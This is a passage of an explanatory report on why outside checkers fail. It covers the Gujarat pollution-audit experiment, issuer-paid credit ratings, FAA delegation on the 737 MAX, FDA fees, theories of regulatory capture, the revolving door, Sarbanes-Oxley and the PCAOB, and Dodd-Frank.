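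Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

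### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If auditors had received more money but nobody had repeated their readings, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers. If the colleges had repeated readings but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. In the first model's terms, random assignment reduced *L* and the repeat readings raised *q*.

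The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. The auditors had probably still been understating pollution until then. This comparison is weaker than the main one because something else could have changed at the same time.

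The experiment is strong evidence that the same checker will behave differently depending on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone checks its work. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond pollution. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading ten days later to see whether the auditor told the truth, but nobody can check that soon a rating that predicts whether a bond will default in the next seven years. A regulator could still assign rating agencies at random, but it would have to wait years to learn which of them deserved a bonus.

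The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who repeated their readings.

In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's ordinary market. But that incentive was not enough to keep most audits honest.

### When S&P began charging issuers

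The history of the rating agencies offers a rougher test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to match them after it began charging issuers.

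Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a change in the bonds cannot explain why the gap closed. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or had weaker credit, which suggests that it had not simply become more optimistic in general. Those are the bonds for which an agency has most to gain by pleasing the issuer, or the issuer has most to gain from a generous rating.

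But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that an issuer with a contract has a closer relationship with the agency and may share nonpublic information with it. He found that after Moody's and S&P started charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. If issuers did share such information, some of S&P's ratings may have risen because the information was reassuring.

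Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still give them the benefit of the doubt. A company that looks weak to outsiders may have the most to gain by showing an agency its private finances, so the higher ratings for weaker credits fit either account. The link with larger fees fits Jiang and colleagues' account better, unless the issuers who paid more also revealed more. The evidence comes from corporate bonds in the 1970s, where concern for its reputation should restrain an agency more than it does with complex securities.

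### Does competition help?

More recent comparisons mostly favour agencies that investors pay. The best-known American example is Egan-Jones, which began rating companies in the 1990s and sold its ratings to investors. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2012) found its ratings superior to those that issuers paid for, according to Griffin and colleagues. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. Duflo and colleagues report that the gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is what the first model predicts, because *L* is larger for a bigger client.

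Egan-Jones differed from its larger rivals in its official status as well as in who paid it. The SEC did not recognise it until the end of 2007, so for most of the period investors could not use its ratings to satisfy the rules. People who bought them presumably wanted the information. The agency's better record may therefore be partly due to its lack of official status, as well as to its source of income.

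Competition from Egan-Jones also seems to have improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to assess, according to a 2012 study by Xia that Griffin and colleagues cite.

The growth of Fitch, the third large agency, apparently had the opposite effect. In *Reputation and competition*, Becker and Milbourn (2009) compared industries in which Fitch had different market shares. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less accurate. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have risen anyway, so this does not prove that competition caused either change.

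If both findings are right, the effect of competition depends on whether the new agency competes for issuers or for investors. Fitch gave issuers another place to go if they disliked a rating, which raised the fees that Moody's and S&P could expect to lose by being strict (a higher *L* in the first model). Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that issuers had not paid for, which made it easier to notice when S&P was too generous (a higher *q*).

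Bolton and colleagues' theory gives another reason to doubt that more issuer-paid agencies will help. In their model, two truthful agencies serve the market less well than one, because issuers have more chances to shop for a favorable rating. This result depends on some investors being trusting, since an investor who knew that issuers shop would be suspicious of a missing rating. Two truthful agencies still do more good than a single agency that inflates its ratings, so a monopoly is not always better. The best arrangement in the model is two agencies, with every issuer required to buy ratings from both. Each agency then gets its fee whatever it concludes, and investors see both opinions.

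The evidence that companies shop for corporate bond ratings is mixed. Becker and Milbourn found no sign of it. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), whom Griffin and colleagues cite, found some evidence of it near the line between investment grade and junk, where a rating one step higher is worth the most to an issuer.

### Would it be enough to make investors pay?

Investors do not always want accurate ratings. Cole and Cooley argued this about investors bound by rules, and investors who already own a bond also have a reason to dislike a downgrade, because it lowers the bond's price. If a few large investors provided most of an agency's income, the agency could fear losing them as much as Moody's and S&P feared losing the big banks.

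Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that agencies inflate ratings to win business. But he rejects the assumption that ratings would become more accurate just because issuers stopped choosing and paying the agencies. That change would remove a reason to be lenient without giving agencies a reason to be careful. In Gujarat the bonus for accuracy provided such a reason, and Lucas thinks that revenue from investors might provide one for rating agencies.

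An agency that works for investors may be more independent, but if Bonsall is right, it loses some of the private information that issuers share with an agency they have hired. This may not matter much for a corporate bond, because companies publish detailed accounts. It would matter more for a product whose main risks are visible only from inside the firm that makes it.

Gujarat avoided part of this trade-off because the law gave plants a reason to let auditors in, whoever had chosen them. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, under both the old and new rules, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that some of the dirtiest were among them.

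## Were the checkers captured, or did they lack the means to check?

A checker may approve a dangerous product to please the firm, or because it knows too little or lacks the power to refuse. Paying auditors from a central fund made them more honest in Gujarat, but it would not have helped the FAA engineers who had never heard of the MCAS redesign. After a disaster, critics tend to blame regulatory capture, as the House committee did over the 737 MAX, but capture is hard to prove.

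### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

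Stigler started from the fact that governments can compel people and firms can't. An industry might use this power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its products or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then claim a share of it. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, though by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry just as much. Voters put up with such policies because each loses little and would have to spend time learning about them. A few large companies can organise much more easily, an argument Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

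Stigler's main test used the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks were less of a threat) and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The result for rail journeys supports his theory, but the result for roads fits a government protecting the public, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

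Stigler thought people should infer a regulation's real purpose from its effects. But every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a beneficiary will find one, whatever the regulation's purpose.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss say that a convincing claim of capture needs three things:

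- a statement of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They also require the shift to be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision is not enough, and neither is a motive. If neighbours hear a son quarrelling with his father days before the father is murdered, the police should talk to the son, but a court should not convict him on that evidence.

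Scholars have often accepted weak evidence of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take the railroads' view. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted. The embarrassing emails from the rating agencies deserve similar caution.

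Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this with a simple formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss that capture causes. If any net benefit makes a regulation worth having, capture is weak when

*B* − *K* − *C* > 0

and strong when the total is negative. With benefits of 100 and costs of 60, capture that costs the public 15 still leaves it 25 better off than with no regulation. If capture costs 50, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most capture is weak.

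In Stigler's account, industries wanted rules that kept rivals out. Companies now more often want weaker rules or less enforcement, and Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture corrosive. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation as the cure for capture, but when capture is corrosive, deregulation could give the industry what it wanted.

### Shared outlooks and too much paper

Officials may favour an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one of the experiments he cites, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a visit by a new consumer protection agency to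 a large financial firm. When an executive mistook an official from the firm's usual regulator for one of the visitors, the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that this kind of influence is very hard to prove. An official who agrees with a bank can nearly always give a respectable reason for doing so. Carpenter and Moss apply their three tests here too, so a change in how regulators think counts as capture only if firms set out to cause it and the public suffered.

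Regulators can also have too much to read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how well-funded groups bombard an agency with letters, technical comments and appeals while it writes a rule. American law obliges the agency to consider all of it and does not limit how much anyone sends. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, leaving fewer people to challenge what remains. Wagner thinks this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to overwhelm them. Without intent, it would fail Carpenter and Moss's third test for capture, but it may serve the public just as badly.

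Wagner's main examples are environmental rules. Her theory doesn't fit the 737 MAX well, because important facts about MCAS never reached the people at the FAA who needed them.

### Which of the three cases pass?

To tell capture from a lack of means, it helps to ask what the checker knew when it decided and whether it could have refused.

The rating agencies come closest to meeting all three tests, although they were private firms and Carpenter and Moss were writing about public regulation. Investors needed accurate ratings, but the agency that Griffin and Tang studied usually approved larger AAA layers than its own model supported. It had the model's results, so ignorance cannot explain the larger layers. Issuers could also switch to another agency if one was strict.

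Ignorance may explain some of the flaws in the models themselves, but an agency winning business with a lenient model had little reason to listen to the specialists who criticised it.

In the 737 MAX case, the evidence about Boeing's conduct is much stronger than the evidence about whether the FAA favoured the company. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. This serves as the statement of the public interest, and the aircraft fell short of it. Boeing employees had deliberately played down the novelty of MCAS, which might count towards capture because Carpenter and Moss's definition covers any method of influence. But a company can mislead a regulator that doesn't favour it. The international panel's findings suggest that FAA staff lacked knowledge more than willingness to check, and the agency had few engineers overseeing Boeing.

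The House committee's broader complaint was that the FAA had delegated too much of its work. The FAA did delegate more of the MAX's certification plans as the project went on, but proving capture would also require showing that this was against the public interest and that the industry brought it about. Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on why capture is hard to prove. A regulator that needs specialised information from an industry may favour that industry even while trying to serve the public, and the result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

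Drug review is harder to judge. The industry has obvious influence because it negotiates the FDA's goals. In POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, Carpenter called the system "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted that the industry would push for changes in the next negotiation if the FDA consistently missed its deadlines.

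The results of the other two tests are less clear. The public has an interest in both speed and safety, patients' groups had also wanted faster reviews, and the evidence that the fee law made drugs less safe is mixed. Any capture here is probably weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense, since few people would prefer no drug review at all.

The FDA's two best-known failures also have different explanations. The agency lacked the legal power to order a new label for Vioxx. It could have refused to approve Aduhelm and knew that the evidence was weak, but approved the drug after working unusually closely with Biogen. Aduhelm is therefore much better evidence of capture, though it is a single decision.

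The six failure patterns were present to different degrees in the three cases:

| Failure pattern | Mortgage ratings | 737 MAX | Drug review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checked party chooses or pays the checker | Strong: issuers did both | Strong for delegated work: Boeing chose and paid the staff who acted for the FAA | Partial: companies pay fees but cannot choose another regulator |
| The checker depends on the checked party's knowledge | Partial: agencies had their own models | Strong: the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes mattered | Partial: companies run the trials, but the FDA reanalyses the data |
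| Deadlines or commercial pressure shape the review | Strong: agencies competed for deals | Strong: Boeing was racing Airbus and wanted to avoid simulator training | Strong effect on timing, uncertain effect on safety |
| Rules make the approval valuable whether or not it is accurate | Strong: many investors needed rated bonds | Strong: Boeing needed a certificate | Strong, though Medicare restricted payment for Aduhelm |
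| Errors surface late and are shared by all checkers | Strong: Moody's and S&P failed together | Partial: the first crash came 19 months after approval | Partial: Vioxx was on sale for five years |
| The checker suffers little when wrong | Strong: agencies kept their other business | Mixed: the FAA faced severe criticism and took back some powers from Boeing | Mixed: Congress criticised the FDA but gave it more power |

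The ratings case has the most "strong" entries in the table, which fits the evidence that the agencies were willing to be lenient. The regulator depended most on the firm's knowledge in the MAX case, where it understood least. The table cannot show which pattern did the most damage, because every case had several.

### The revolving door

Critics often cite the revolving door, the movement of staff between checkers and the firms they check, as evidence of capture. An analyst who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to treat it leniently. But if banks want to hire people who are good at judging risk, the analyst also has a reason to do careful work.

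There is evidence for both. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general optimism does not explain the result.

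Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 ratings of securities from 2000 to 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined prestigious investment banks. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating, and compared analysts who rated similar products at the same time. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 5.5 percentage points more likely to join one of these banks in a given period, compared with an average chance of about 7%.

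Because banks might have been hiring analysts who were already talented, Kempf tested whether the same analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved, for instance because banks were expanding. A rise of one standard deviation in those chances improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. General optimism did not help an analyst's career, but optimism about a particular bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank.

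This may explain why studies of the revolving door disagree. In the 2017 draft of the article, Kempf noted that researchers tend to find favouritism when they study people who dealt directly with their future employer. One such study found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Researchers who study job moves in general tend to find the opposite. One of these studies found that private law firms were more likely to hire the SEC's tougher lawyers.

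Kempf concluded in that draft that the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause of the bad ratings before 2008. Her evidence for this is limited because she compared Moody's analysts with one another, and even the most accurate of them could have been too generous if the whole agency was. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, a study that used LinkedIn profiles, found that issuers employing more former rating analysts were more likely to have inflated ratings. Those analysts may have won favours from old colleagues or known how to design deals that would pass the agency's model.

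Kempf's results support a narrow restriction on analysts' job moves. Barring analysts from joining firms whose products they recently rated would remove the temptation she found, but barring them from joining any bank would also remove much of their incentive to be accurate.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Rules about independence do not give checkers the information they need. An FAA engineer with no connection to Boeing would still have needed someone to tell her that MCAS had become four times as powerful. A rule requiring Boeing to report such changes, or the freedom to talk directly to its engineers, would have helped her more. Better knowledge also does not remove a conflict of interest, so a better model would have done little for a credit rating agency that was already approving more than its model allowed.

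A regulator can gain expertise most quickly by hiring people from the industry, but Kwak argues that this could make capture worse, because recruits bring the industry's outlook with them and may expect to go back. He notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Moss and Carpenter suggest drawing on experts from varied backgrounds and assigning some staff to argue against the agency's preferred view. Academics are an imperfect alternative, since the economist Luigi Zingales has argued that industries can influence them too.

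The fees that give the drug industry influence over the FDA also pay for the reviewers the agency needs to resist it. RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting, PDUFA* reports that researchers warned the agency needed the fees to keep enough reviewers after the 2025 layoffs. The fees do not protect the FDA from politics, because it stops collecting them during a government shutdown, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026). Abolishing the fees without replacing the money would reduce the industry's influence but leave the FDA less able to do its work.

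### The trouble with studying scandals

Mortgage ratings, the 737 MAX and Vioxx attracted attention because they went wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 checkers, and 900 are paid by the firms they check. If 2% of checkers fail regardless of who pays them, 18 of those 900 will fail, along with two of the other 100. Anyone who studied only the failures would find that the checked firm had paid in 90% of cases, and might blame the payment for failures it did not cause.

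Scandals also encourage people to see capture where it did not occur. In 1927 the regulator of American radio refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters, and historians often said existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators called the agency that oversaw offshore drilling a classic captured regulator. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry influenced it, but so did voters and elected politicians, who had given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

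Some of the evidence on checkers avoids this problem, including the Gujarat experiment and Carpenter's comparison of last-minute drug approvals with others. The rating agencies' better record with corporate bonds is also a useful comparison. We can learn more about causes from these comparisons than from further scandals.

None of the work discussed here includes an equally good comparison for delegated certification. To make one, researchers would need to choose a set of aircraft designs without regard to their safety records, record how much of each design the manufacturer's staff had approved, and count the faults that emerged later. Fatal crashes are too rare for this, so the count would have to include lesser faults, such as those that led the FAA to order repairs. Researchers would also have to adjust for the difficulty of the work, because a simple comparison could make delegation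 look safer than it is if the FAA had kept the riskiest parts for itself.

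## Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act make company auditors more reliable?

Congress thoroughly reformed the rules for company auditors in 2002, after the energy trader Enron collapsed, and researchers have had more than two decades to look for the effects.

### How Enron's auditor failed

Enron was the seventh largest publicly traded company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the five big international accounting firms, had approved its accounts year after year. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there.

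Enron had kept debts and losses off its books by dealing with partnerships that it treated as separate businesses, some run by its own chief financial officer. Four of these arrangements, called the Raptors, supposedly protected Enron against losses on its investments. But they relied on Enron's own shares to cover those losses, so a fall in the share price could remove the protection just when Enron needed it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that Andersen had advocated the accounting method used for the Raptors. Andersen later decided that the method broke accounting rules, and the correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

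A committee of Enron's board found that Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advising on the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen called the committee's inquiry a self-review meant to shift the blame. But Andersen had helped design the accounts, so it could not reject them without admitting its own mistake.

One of Andersen's accounting specialists, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep Enron.

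Laskawy's argument about reputation implies that this should not have happened, since Enron provided just over half a percent of Andersen's annual revenue of about $9 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on Enron. Losing the client would have hurt him far more than the firm, while he shared the risk to the firm's reputation with its other partners.

Andersen suffered more for its failure than the rating agencies did for theirs. After its staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The collapse left only the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to audit most large companies, which makes it harder for regulators to threaten any of them with closure.

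### What the law changed

Before 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some reformers now propose to copy for auditors of AI companies. The act made six main changes:

- The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.
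- An auditor may not do most kinds of consulting for a company it audits, or keep its books. It may still sell the company tax advice.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, a job that executives had often done.
- The chief executive and the finance chief must sign the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
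- Each year, managers must assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and theft. In larger companies the auditor must test these controls too.

The act also makes an audit firm give up a client for a year if someone from the audit team becomes one of the client's top executives. Kempf's results support this kind of narrow restriction on job moves.

The company still pays the auditor and can still replace it. The audit committee helps only if its members will challenge the executives. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's board knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and that most of its outside members had financial ties to the company. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change audit firms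 regularly, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition from business and the House of Representatives.

### Did inspections improve audits?

The act's effect on American companies is hard to measure because most of its rules took effect together and applied to nearly everyone. Foreign auditors allow a better comparison. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including foreign ones, but some foreign governments refused to allow inspections. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

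The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more serious flaws in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting their accounts to make profits look better. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, and the later difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. The change in clients' accounts would be harder to explain if auditors were only issuing more warnings to protect themselves. The study is good evidence of an effect but doesn't quite prove one, because the countries that admitted inspectors may have changed in other ways at the same time.

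Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared American companies that inspections reached at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once its auditor had come under the new regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that companies had to sell new shares at a larger discount if they used a small auditor that the PCAOB had found deficient. Part of the reason may be that weak companies choose weak auditors, but the result suggests that an auditor's bad inspection can cost its clients money and so give them a reason to look for a better auditor.

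### What the tests of internal controls cost

The tests of internal controls drew the most complaints. In 2003 the SEC estimated that managers' part of the work would cost the average company about $91,000 a year. A 2005 survey of mostly large companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found that the average first-year cost was about $4.4 million, including the auditor's part. The tests also revealed problems that year, when about one company in six reported at least one serious flaw in its controls.

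Small companies bore the heaviest burden relative to their size. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold at which the tests became compulsory. The tests roughly doubled audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance they reduced the companies' market value.

Congress permanently exempted companies below that size from the auditor's test in 2010. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but cost them $719 million in earnings because they did not fix flaws that an auditor would have exposed. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on a statistical guess about which companies had unreported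 flaws. Iliev studied the tests earlier, when they were new and most expensive, before regulators simplified them in 2007.

### KPMG gets the list

An inspection is most informative if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will choose. In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings, but not which ones. The PCAOB follows the same principle. It picks some audits for their risk and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

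KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, used leaked information to prepare for them. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later leaked more lists. In 2016 KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits before the inspectors arrived, during the weeks when auditors may still complete their files. A KPMG partner who learned of the leak reported it in early 2017. The firm then told the regulators and dismissed six people, five of them partners. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle with the SEC and admitted the facts.

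The leak is a clearer example of harm from the revolving door than most of the evidence on rating analysts, because the people who moved took confidential information with them. It also shows that inspections mattered to KPMG, which would have had no use for the list if poor results had no consequences.

### Wirecard

European rules went further than American ones in some ways. By 2016 the European Union had limited the consulting that auditors could do for their clients and required companies to change audit firms, normally every ten years. Germany also had a public body to oversee auditors. Yet EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest accounts because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Philippine banks apparently did not exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

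The money had supposedly been in a Singapore bank before that. The *Financial Times* reported that for about three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking that bank directly. Checking a bank balance takes no special expertise, and limiting consulting or changing audit firms every ten years doesn't make an auditor do it.

Outsiders reported problems at Wirecard well before EY did. The *Financial Times* published allegations of false accounting in early 2019, and Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

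### The PCAOB since 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The PCAOB kept its legal powers, but its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

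The PCAOB cut its budget from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The cuts included $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement (Gunderson Dettmer, *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

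Enforcement has also declined. The PCAOB took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB completed most of those cases before Williams left.

Meanwhile, inspectors began to find far fewer bad audits. The PCAOB counts an audit as deficient if the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. Among the Big Four, the share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The later figures come from the PCAOB and from Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*:

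| Share of inspected audits found deficient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| American firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| American firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

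These rates do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors concentrate on risky ones. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB notes in its 2026 report on Deloitte. Only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. Companies may not discover every error, though, so more accounts could have been wrong.

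George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the Big Four's earlier progress would have brought their rate to between 14% and 17%. He puts the odds that chance produced the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell the most, from 28% to 5%. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and Kramer suspects that some did so successfully, though he admits that this is speculation. One of his reasons is that the board approved the four reports on different dates over nine weeks, whereas all four had carried the same date a year earlier.

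His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a change in how inspectors chose the audits. The other firms' results do not identify the cause either. The rate for other large American firms fell from 52% to 18%, which should not have happened if the board had been protecting only the Big Four. The rate for foreign firms in the global networks rose slightly, though it should have fallen if inspectors had gone easier on everyone. Outsiders cannot check, because the law keeps draft findings and appeals confidential. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working out what had caused the results.

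The answer could affect the PCAOB's funding as well as its reputation. In a personal *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one board member criticised the spending plan and argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified more money and staff, falling ones should justify less. By that reasoning, an overseer that became too lenient would find fewer deficiencies, look successful and lose some of the staff it needed to discover its mistake.

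The board also proposed in June 2026 to drop a requirement, adopted two years earlier, that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Logothetis wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients and says this could let them examine more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

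The firms know their clients best, and a good assessment could save inspectors time. But CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* reports that Logothetis has also likened the PCAOB to the FAA, with the job of preventing "crashes". The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes to the 737 MAX were significant, and it missed MCAS. An audit firm that overlooked a risk or chose not to mention it could steer inspectors away from the audits they most needed to see. Choosing some audits at random, as the PCAOB did in 2024, would limit that danger.

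## Did the Dodd-Frank rules make credit ratings more reliable?

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 increased rating agencies' supervision and legal risk and tried to make investors less dependent on ratings, but it still let issuers pay for their own ratings. Congress had treated auditors similarly after Enron, giving them a new overseer but letting companies go on paying them. Two legal scholars, Lynch and Darcy, had already warned that disclosure rules alone would not fix the conflict of interest. Lynch thought many investors could not correct for an agency's bias even if they knew about it, and wanted public money to pay for some ratings. Darcy, in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis*, favoured penalties for agencies whose ratings performed badly.

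### What happened to each reform

Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to stop using credit ratings in their rules and find other measures of risk, and most did so over the next few years. Bank regulators, for example, replaced ratings of securitised loans with a formula based on late payments in the loan pool and the size of the layers that take losses first.

This seems to have made a good rating less valuable. *The Game Changer*, a study of new corporate bonds, found that companies near the line between investment grade and junk became less likely to buy a third rating, usually from Fitch. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about which side of the line a company belonged on, the third rating affected the company's borrowing costs much less than before. But the act did not cover private investment contracts, many of which still mention ratings, or the state officials who regulate insurers.

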